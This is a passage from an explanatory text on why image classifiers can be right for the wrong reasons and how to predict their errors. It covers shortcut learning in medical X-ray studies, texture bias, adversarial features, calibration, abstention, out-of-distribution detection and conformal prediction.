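| ImageNet-A (chosen because they fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

This measure tests each circuit only on images of its own class, so the circuits' much higher scores don't show that they are more accurate than the network they come from. A crocodile circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100 per cent. The small network would also score higher without filter B if the test contained only vertical lines.

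The ImageNet-A result also shows that a circuit may not explain the full network's answers. The full network gets 93 per cent of these images wrong, but the certified circuits label nearly all of them correctly, so what the circuits compute cannot be the reason for the full network's errors.

For digital watches, certification dropped units that responded to hands and wrists, which Anani and colleagues count as removing spurious features. An auditor might want those units kept, because if the full network uses wrists to recognise watches, a circuit without them would not show this. The ImageNet circuits also keep about a third of the units at each block's output, or roughly 10,000 in ResNet-101, which is far too many for a person to read.

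They contrast their guarantee with one by Hadad and colleagues (2026), who use mathematical verification to prove that a fixed circuit stays faithful to a network under small changes to the input. This proof comes closer to explaining one classification, but so far the method works only for small networks on simple image collections such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. With either guarantee, someone still has to find out what the units do. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend deriving different predictions from each possible account of a unit's role and testing them.

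In November 2026, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, where several of the researchers behind *Certified Circuits* work, announced a method that names what a network detects. According to the press release, idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), the method explains results in terms people can understand and shows the image regions behind them. The underlying paper, *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and applies a sparse autoencoder to each small patch of the image. The program names each latent after the word with the most similar CLIP representation, and a classifier then works from these named concepts. In a study of about 1,000 concepts, each rated by five people, participants mostly found the concepts consistent.

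The classifier's input is a list of named concepts with locations, so a user can see which concepts supported a label. Grad-CAM does not show this. But the version of CLIP in the paper is a transformer, so the results are not evidence about convolutional networks. The concepts come from CLIP's final layer, and Wittenmayer and colleagues do not explain how the earlier layers turn pixels into those concepts.

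## Correct classifications made for the wrong reasons

A network can give the right label because of a shortcut, just as Pomerleau's network steered well by using the grass until the van reached a bridge. Engineers usually test a classifier on images it did not train on. These tend to come from the same collection as the training images, so a shortcut that works on one set also works on the other.

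### How training rewards a shortcut

Suppose a network is learning to recognise horses from pictures with a photographer's name tag printed in the corner. One hidden unit responds to the horse's outline with an activation of 1, and another responds to the tag with an activation of 2. If both output weights start at 0, the network gives the first horse picture a probability of 0.5, so the output error is −0.5. Each weight changes in proportion to its unit's activation, so one step at a learning rate of 1 raises the outline's weight to 0.5 and the tag's weight to 1.

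| Picture | Score | Probability of "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Horse with a tag | 0.5×1 + 1×2 = 2.5 | 0.924 |
| Horse without a tag | 0.5×1 = 0.5 | 0.622 |
| Car with a tag | 1×2 = 2 | 0.881 |

The tag now adds four times as much to the score as the outline does, because both its activation and its weight are twice as large. Nothing in the loss favours the outline. If every horse picture in the test set has a tag and no other picture does, a network that relies on the tag can be as accurate as one that relies on the horse.

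### The photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a real classifier that made correct classifications for the wrong reasons. They compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises the statistics of small image patches. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The two were almost equally good at identifying horses, with average precisions of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

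The convolutional network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag that nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the convolutional network.

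The convolutional network used a different shortcut. It needed square images, so a program padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. Around aeroplanes this usually produced smooth blue stripes, which the network used as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers missed this when they looked at heatmaps one by one, and found it only after a program grouped all the heatmaps by similarity. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

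Researchers often call such cases Clever Hans behaviour. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes Hans as a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' facial expressions. He could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In medicine, a shortcut can make a network look much better than it is. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent of those from NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana.

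They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with about 7 million weights, on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They set aside a fifth of the patients at those two hospitals for testing and used the Indiana X-rays only as an outside test. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

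| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both hospitals reached 0.931 on their combined test set, but it did no better within either hospital than the network trained there alone. Most of its advantage must therefore have come from comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

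Knowing the hospital helps a lot in these comparisons, because about 91 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80 per cent of the other X-rays came from NIH. Without using the image, a program could rank every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Given a random pneumonia case and a random other X-ray, it would rank the pneumonia case higher with a probability of about 0.91×0.80 = 0.73. In another quarter of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

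The network trained on both hospitals scored only 0.815 in Indiana, so its score on the original hospitals was misleading. There is no sign that combining the data made the network worse at a new hospital, since 0.815 was still the highest of the three Indiana scores. However, the Indiana data contained just 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences between the scores may be due to chance.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It classified more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images correctly. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the token was not necessary. In a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty, perhaps because of differences in scanners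 or image compression.

They then varied how strongly pneumonia correlated with the hospital. Each new training set included 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
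| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were more unequal, the networks did better at the original hospitals and worse in Indiana. The last column is imprecise because there were few Indiana cases, but the pattern is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

Training and using a network at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their X-rays apart without error. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1 per cent compared with 32.8 per cent in the emergency department.

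### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Two years later, many research groups reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt typical networks of this kind, again with DenseNet-121. Following the earlier work, their dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so any difference between the sources perfectly predicted the label.

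DeGrave and colleagues made a second dataset from more similar sources, with 1,596 images from a COVID-19 collection and 96,270 negative images, all from the region of Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same dataset. When tested on the other dataset, networks trained on one had an AUC of 0.76 and those trained on the other had 0.70, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

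The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. This suggests that harder Spanish cases don't fully explain the drop, though doctors may publish X-rays in which the disease is especially easy to see. Simpler networks had the same drop.

Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues tested how these features affected the network's output by editing X-rays. The table shows the outputs for three of their examples, converted to probabilities.

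| Edit | Probability of COVID-19 before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray gets the marker from a positive one | about 1 in a million | 0.50 |
| Positive X-ray gets the marker from a negative one | 0.99995 | 0.988 |
| Shoulders in a negative X-ray move to the top corners | about 1 in 76,000 | 0.008 |

In each case, at most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The marker was clearly important, but the second row shows that it did not determine the answer alone. DeGrave and colleagues also found evidence that networks can learn real signs of disease. They trained a separate program to make negative X-rays look positive, and it changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers and borders.

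Testing a network at another hospital reveals only the shortcuts that fail there. In both datasets, patients with COVID-19 tended to be positioned differently from those without it. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well in the other dataset as in their own. Some of the remaining performance at new hospitals may therefore come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease, although they did not measure that share directly.

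Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that might work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that detects the tube instead could do well in tests and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Texture or shape

In ordinary photographs, it is less obvious which features are the wrong ones. An elephant's skin is a real property of elephants, but people would still recognise a grey statue of a cat as a cat. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested what networks do when shape and texture conflict. They made 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, using a program that applies the style of one image to another. Ten people and four networks classified the pictures, choosing from 16 classes. The table covers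 only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

A network can contain units that detect parts of shapes and still rely more on texture than on shape when it chooses a label. InceptionV1, which has a well-understood family of curve detectors, is an example.

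Training on ImageNet does little to make a network rely on shape rather than texture. Geirhos and colleagues report that a modified ResNet-50 had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet test images, although it could combine evidence only from patches of 9×9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape. To make texture useless, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting. When trained and tested on these images, the patch-based design scored 10.0 per cent by the same measure, compared with 79.0 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on the repainted images also raised the ordinary network's share of shape choices in the conflict test from 22 to 81 per cent.

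*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traced much of the preference for texture to data augmentation. The random crops used in training can remove an object's outline. Gentler cropping, combined with blur, noise and colour changes, produced networks that classified images by shape most of the time. Changing the architecture had a smaller effect, but researchers still try it. For example, *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) spreads out the positions that each pooling step compares.

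In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conflict test. The texture in its pictures often covered the background as well as the object, which increased the amount of texture, and it also carried colour and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed the silhouette of each class, which may have biased them towards shape.

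In their own test, they removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy as a share of the accuracy on unaltered images. They reduced texture by blurring fine detail while keeping edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3×3 grid disrupts the overall outline, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up smaller parts.

| | Less texture | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | No colour |
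|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 91% | 94% | 61% | 96% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that better training reduces the dependence. The comparison is not quite even, though, because by their own measures a blurring filter nearly identical to the one they used left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which could cause errors unrelated to the loss of shape.

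The two tests also measure different things, since a network may rely on texture when the cues conflict and still classify images without it when shape is available. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues included pictures of many bottles side by side, which contain plenty of local shape. Both studies found that networks depend more than people do on small details. In further tests by Burgert and colleagues, medical networks relied more on colour, while networks for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

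### Features that people cannot see

Some useful features may not correspond to anything people notice. Adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a network give the wrong label, are evidence for this. A program makes one by adjusting the pixels of an ordinary image to raise the score of the wrong class, using gradient ascent as in feature visualisation. The result still looks like the original to a person.

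Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the small image changes that fool a network contain real information about the wrong class. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image until a trained network gave it a randomly chosen label, then stored it under that label, so a picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

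In a harder version, every class had its own fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from what people can see would then call real dogs "cat" and get nearly every test image wrong. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of the test images correctly, so the faint patterns that had made the original network classify the dogs as cats must also occur in photographs of real cats. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, meaning that they predict the label well but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

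Training adjusts a network only to lower its loss, so the network can learn to identify cats by a faint pattern across the whole image as readily as by whiskers. The pattern may even work better on images from the same collection. Reliance on such patterns makes a network harder to explain in human terms.

Other explanations account for some of the same facts:

- Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that small changes add up because networks behave roughly like weighted sums. A 224×224 colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers. If each has a weight of 0.01 in either direction, moving every number by 0.01 in the right direction changes the score by 15.
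- Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 how to make adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. At least some adversarial examples are therefore faults in one particular network.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) blames interference between features that share units. In toy networks, changing the amount of superposition changed how easy they were to fool. In a ResNet-18, the evidence runs the other way, from training against adversarial examples to a reduction in superposition.

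These accounts are compatible, since interference could make a network sensitive to patterns that are also useful. But if Cammarata is right that superposition is not what muddled InceptionV1, superposition is less likely to be the general cause. The essay *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that the patterns are useful and argues that science needs a theory of artefacts to deal with them. In an experiment it cites, people guessed, well above chance, which labels computers would give to most of the adversarial images they saw, so some of these features may be less alien than they first appear.

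### Equally accurate networks that fail differently

If several features predict the label equally well, the training data do not determine which ones a network will use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Each classified about 76 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the networks.

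They then ran stress tests, which use images that differ from the training set in a chosen way. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary test had not revealed these differences. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina, when the photographs came from a type of camera not in the training data.

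Most research groups had published instructions for building their COVID-19 classifiers rather than the trained weights, and the same instructions can produce a range of networks. A shortcut found in one network may therefore be weaker or absent in another built from the same instructions. DeGrave gave this as a reason for auditing many versions of the classifiers, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

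### How well the remedies work

Balancing the data works well when someone knows what to balance. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, giving both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia almost closed the performance gap between the original hospitals and Indiana. DeGrave and Janizek likewise recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. A common alternative, training the network to ignore the source of an image, also fails if all the positive cases come from one source, because the network would have to ignore the label as well.

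Another remedy is to mark the location of each abnormality in the training images. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) compared a network trained on ordinary labels with one trained on boxes that doctors had drawn around each abnormality. For fractures, the boxes raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.67 on one outside collection and from 0.55 to 0.78 on another. These are large improvements, but an AUC of 0.67 is still poor, and drawing boxes takes doctors far longer than ticking labels.

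According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, simply collecting more images may not help. The paper names shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models that a systematic review found a year into the pandemic. It proposes automatically checking the dataset for suspicious images before training, so that people can review them.

Such checks can also show how common a particular shortcut is. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks to respond only to differences in sharpness or contrast, then tested whether they could separate positive from negative X-rays in four COVID-19 datasets. They could in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging for those three, but each network detects only the shortcut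 it was trained to find. A dataset could pass both checks even if its positive X-rays had a different metal token in the corner from its negative ones.

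## Predicting errors without knowing the reasons

A hospital that uses a network to read chest X-rays may never find out which shortcuts the network relies on. It could still limit the harm if it knew which X-rays the network had probably misread, because a doctor could check those. It would also help to know how many errors to expect in the next thousand X-rays. These are separate problems, because a hospital can know that a tenth of the answers are wrong without knowing which ones, and a score that ranks X-rays by how likely they are to be misread doesn't necessarily show how many errors there are.

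### Confidence and calibration

The usual warning sign for a single image is low confidence, where confidence means the softmax probability of the class the network chose. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the images that it classifies with a confidence of 0.8 should have the correct label. To measure this, researchers sort test images into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

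ECE = sum over bins of (share of images in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 100 images.

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 60 | 0.97 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 |

The expected calibration error is 0.6×0.07 + 0.3×0.10 + 0.1×0 = 0.072. This network is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.882 and an accuracy of 0.81.

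If the network instead gave all 100 images a confidence of 0.81, its ECE would be 0, but nobody could use the confidences to tell which 19 were wrong. Researchers therefore also report an AUC, which here is the probability that a random correct classification has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. The AUC for the table is about 0.69, counting images in the same bin as ties.

The simplest way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides each output score by a number T before the softmax. With scores of 4, 2 and 1, the top class has a probability of 0.84 at T = 1 and 0.63 at T = 2. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled images held back from training. The highest score remains the highest, so the predicted label never changes. With two classes, the order of the images by confidence also stays the same. Temperature scaling therefore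 makes the stated probabilities more accurate but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Calibration became a prominent concern after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared older and newer designs. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of a five-layer LeNet was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much too high.

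Guo and colleagues found that greater depth and width, batch normalisation and weaker weight decay were all associated with worse calibration, although they could not show that these factors caused it. They suggested that once a network labels almost every training image correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising the probabilities it gives to the correct labels, for example from 0.99 to 0.999. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the cross-entropy loss on those images rose.

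This trend did not continue. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 networks and found that several recent families were both accurate and well calibrated. One of these, BiT, consisted of convolutional networks (ResNets) pretrained on large image collections, though the best calibrated were not convolutional.

ConvNeXt is underconfident, unlike the older ResNets, which are overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that a version with 86.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet was right more often than its confidence indicated. The table combines this result with those of Guo and colleagues. The studies used different bins, so small differences between their results mean little.

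| Network | Test images | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 0.094 | 0.016 |

Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence. Label smoothing and MixUp may contribute, since both train a network towards probabilities below 1.

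### Abstention

A network can abstain when its confidence is below a threshold and leave the image to a person. Coverage is the share of images that it still classifies. In the invented example, raising the threshold has this effect:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 16.7% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 10% |

With the highest threshold, a person has to look at 40 images and can catch 13 of the 19 errors. The other six are among the network's most confident answers.

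Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose the threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit with high probability. On ImageNet, their method accepted almost 60 per cent of images and guaranteed, with 99.9 per cent probability, that the correct class would be missing from the network's top five answers for at most 2 per cent of those accepted. Because the threshold comes from labelled examples, the guarantee holds only for new images from the same source.

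*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested confidence under harder conditions. They trained a DenseNet-121 on X-rays from the NIH and used it at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The network flagged a finding, such as an enlarged heart, whenever its score passed a threshold set at the NIH. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with scores furthest above the threshold reduced this to 42.1 per cent.

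The thresholds transferred badly. At the NIH, the network flagged 42.4 per cent of the X-rays that showed oedema (fluid in the lungs), but at Stanford it flagged only 0.8 per cent, because the rest scored below the old threshold. It still ranked Stanford patients with oedema above those without it fairly well, with an AUC above 0.82.

### Calibration under distribution shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changes as images become more distorted. They tested ResNet-50s on ImageNet test images altered by 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths.

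| Method | Median ECE | ECE exceeded on a quarter of the altered sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout (averages many runs with random units switched off) | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.032 | 0.053 |

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starts. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, a 2016 paper, proposed using ensembles to estimate uncertainty. If two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, and a third gives it only 0.10 because it assigns most of the probability to "dog", the average for "cat" is 0.63. Each network was at least 85 per cent confident in its own top answer, and the lower average reflects their disagreement.

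An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation as one network, but Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under moderate or strong distortion, so the ensemble's improvement does not come merely from having more weights.

ConvNeXt behaved differently when Hekler and colleagues distorted ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy fell, but so did its expected calibration error (ECE). Distortion usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, and ConvNeXt had started with too little confidence, so the two faults partly cancelled out. Recalibrating the network on ordinary photographs removed this initial underconfidence, and the recalibrated network had a higher ECE than the original on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to fool classifiers.

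This advantage may not carry over to other kinds of images. Hekler and colleagues tested four networks, including ConvNeXt, on distorted photographs of skin lesions, and the calibration of all four got worse as the error rate rose. They concluded that ConvNeXt's resilience on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar photographs, not from its architecture. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE of the four on the distorted skin images.

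Artificial distortions are also a limited guide to how networks behave on images from a new hospital scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as changes in scanner, country or tissue stain. Ensembles again improved calibration, whichever other method they were combined with. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked best under shift.

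For single networks, adding some photographs of textures, such as fabrics, to the images used to choose the temperature improved calibration under shift, even for medical networks. The photographs had nothing to do with the task, and they often made calibration worse on ordinary test images. For ensembles, they often made it worse under shift as well. An engineer therefore has to decide whether calibration matters more on ordinary or shifted images before knowing what the new images will look like.

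### Unfamiliar images

A classifier can only give the labels it learned in training, so a picture of anything else still gets one of them. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) gave ImageNet classifiers microscope images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian floor decoration. ImageNet has no class for either, and the networks scattered them across many unrelated labels. Networks can be confident in such labels. In a test by Ovadia and colleagues, networks trained on handwritten digits gave many confident answers for pictures of letters.

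Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify images unlike the training data before the network's label is accepted. A detector computes a score for each image and rejects the image if the score passes a threshold. The score may use the network's output probabilities or measure how far the image's activations in a hidden layer are from those of the training images.

How well a method detects unfamiliar images depends heavily on which ones are in the test. For a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, handwritten digits are easier to detect than photographs of bottles and apples, which look more like its training images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found that none was best on every test collection. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) also found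 that results depended on the choice of benchmark.

A useful detector must also accept familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as a dog in a blurred photograph, because the network may still classify them correctly. The OpenOOD comparison found that all current methods performed much worse when the test included such images. Rejecting every unusual image would discard many correct answers and still miss errors on ordinary-looking photographs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) therefore uses separate scores and thresholds for unfamiliar images and for likely mistakes on familiar ones.

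Some failures are unavoidable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that out-of-distribution detectors measure whether an image produces unusual activations or low confidence, which is not the same as whether it is unfamiliar. Suppose the small network was trained on images that each contain one line, and is then given an image with bright left and right columns. Filter A's sum on the right is −1, which ReLU replaces with 0. Both feature maps are then identical to those for the left column alone, so no score based on them can reveal the second line.

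A larger network can lose information in the same way if that information did not help it predict the training labels. Even a detector that examined the pixels directly could not be perfect if the same image could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar source. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that error-free detection is impossible when the two overlap.

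### Do the hidden layers improve prediction?

Confidence reduces the last hidden layer to one number, which discards information. In the small network, averages of 0.5 for filter A and 0.2 for filter B give a score of 0.3, and so do averages of 0.3 and 0. Access to the hidden layers might therefore help predict errors.

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested this on five ImageNet networks, three of them convolutional. They compared 20 scores on 77 collections of distorted, unusual or artistic images. The table shows the average AUC for telling correct classifications from wrong ones.

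| Score | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Distance to the nearest training images in the hidden layer | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance (allows for how activations vary together) | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| TrustScore (compares distances to different classes) | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| CANARY (hidden layer and confidence combined) | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Hidden-layer scores did worse than confidence when used alone. Shin and Kim explain that these distances mostly measure how well an image fits one class compared with the others, which the confidence already reflects. Their own method, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the activations of training images vary most. It then measures how far the remainder is from that of correctly classified training images of the predicted class. Finally, it converts the distance and the confidence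 to percentiles and combines them:

combined score = w × ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(typicality percentile)

A higher typicality percentile means a smaller distance. The best weight w was between 0.70 and 0.95, so most of the useful evidence still came from confidence. CANARY matched or beat confidence by AUC in 379 of 385 comparisons, and its largest loss was 0.0002. The gains were largest for networks whose confidence predicted errors poorly, but they were small, at 0.005 and 0.009 for the two networks in the table. For two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, the hidden-layer part alone predicted errors little better than guessing.

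*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also cites careful evaluations in which more elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones based on the network's outputs. Roschewitz and colleagues adjusted the temperature for each image according to distances in the hidden layers. This helped considerably with mammograms, worsened some results on tissue slides and had little effect on three other tasks.

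Heatmaps did not help a program predict errors either. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each Grad-CAM heatmap was concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to a predictor based on confidence never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011, and it lowered the AUC by 0.023 for the DenseNet's flags in Hanoi. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong, other things being equal. In Hanoi they were more likely to be right, so a rule learned at the NIH would have the relationship backwards there.

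There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from such maps. In a network that ends by averaging each feature map, the heatmap's values before its final ReLU add up to the class score, so only their arrangement can add information beyond the score. For example, the Grad-CAM map for the small network's left column has two values of 0.15 and two of 0, which add up to its score of 0.3.

All these comparisons treat the hidden activations as numbers without meanings, so they do not test whether understanding the units would help predict errors. By reading ALVINN's weights, Pomerleau did identify a kind of image on which the network steered badly. Doing the same for ResNet-50 would require explaining far more units than anyone has managed.

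### Conformal prediction

The direct way to find the error rate on new images is to label a random sample of them. If the true rate is 20 per cent, a sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within four percentage points. Without labels, an engineer has to assume something about how the new images relate to the old ones.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, makes this assumption explicit. It gives a set of possible labels instead of one and limits how often the correct label is missing. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and an engineer has 19 labelled calibration images that the network did not train on. The method has three steps:

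1. For each calibration image, compute 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label.
2. Sort the 19 results and take the 18th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new image, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is no greater than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An image with probabilities of 0.55 for "cat", 0.35 for "fox" and 0.10 for "dog" gets the set {cat, fox}.

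If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its result is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. In 18 of those places, it is no greater than the threshold, so the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 18/20, or 90 per cent. With n calibration images and an error limit of α, the threshold is the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated, and requires no knowledge of its hidden layers, although a poor network produces larger sets.

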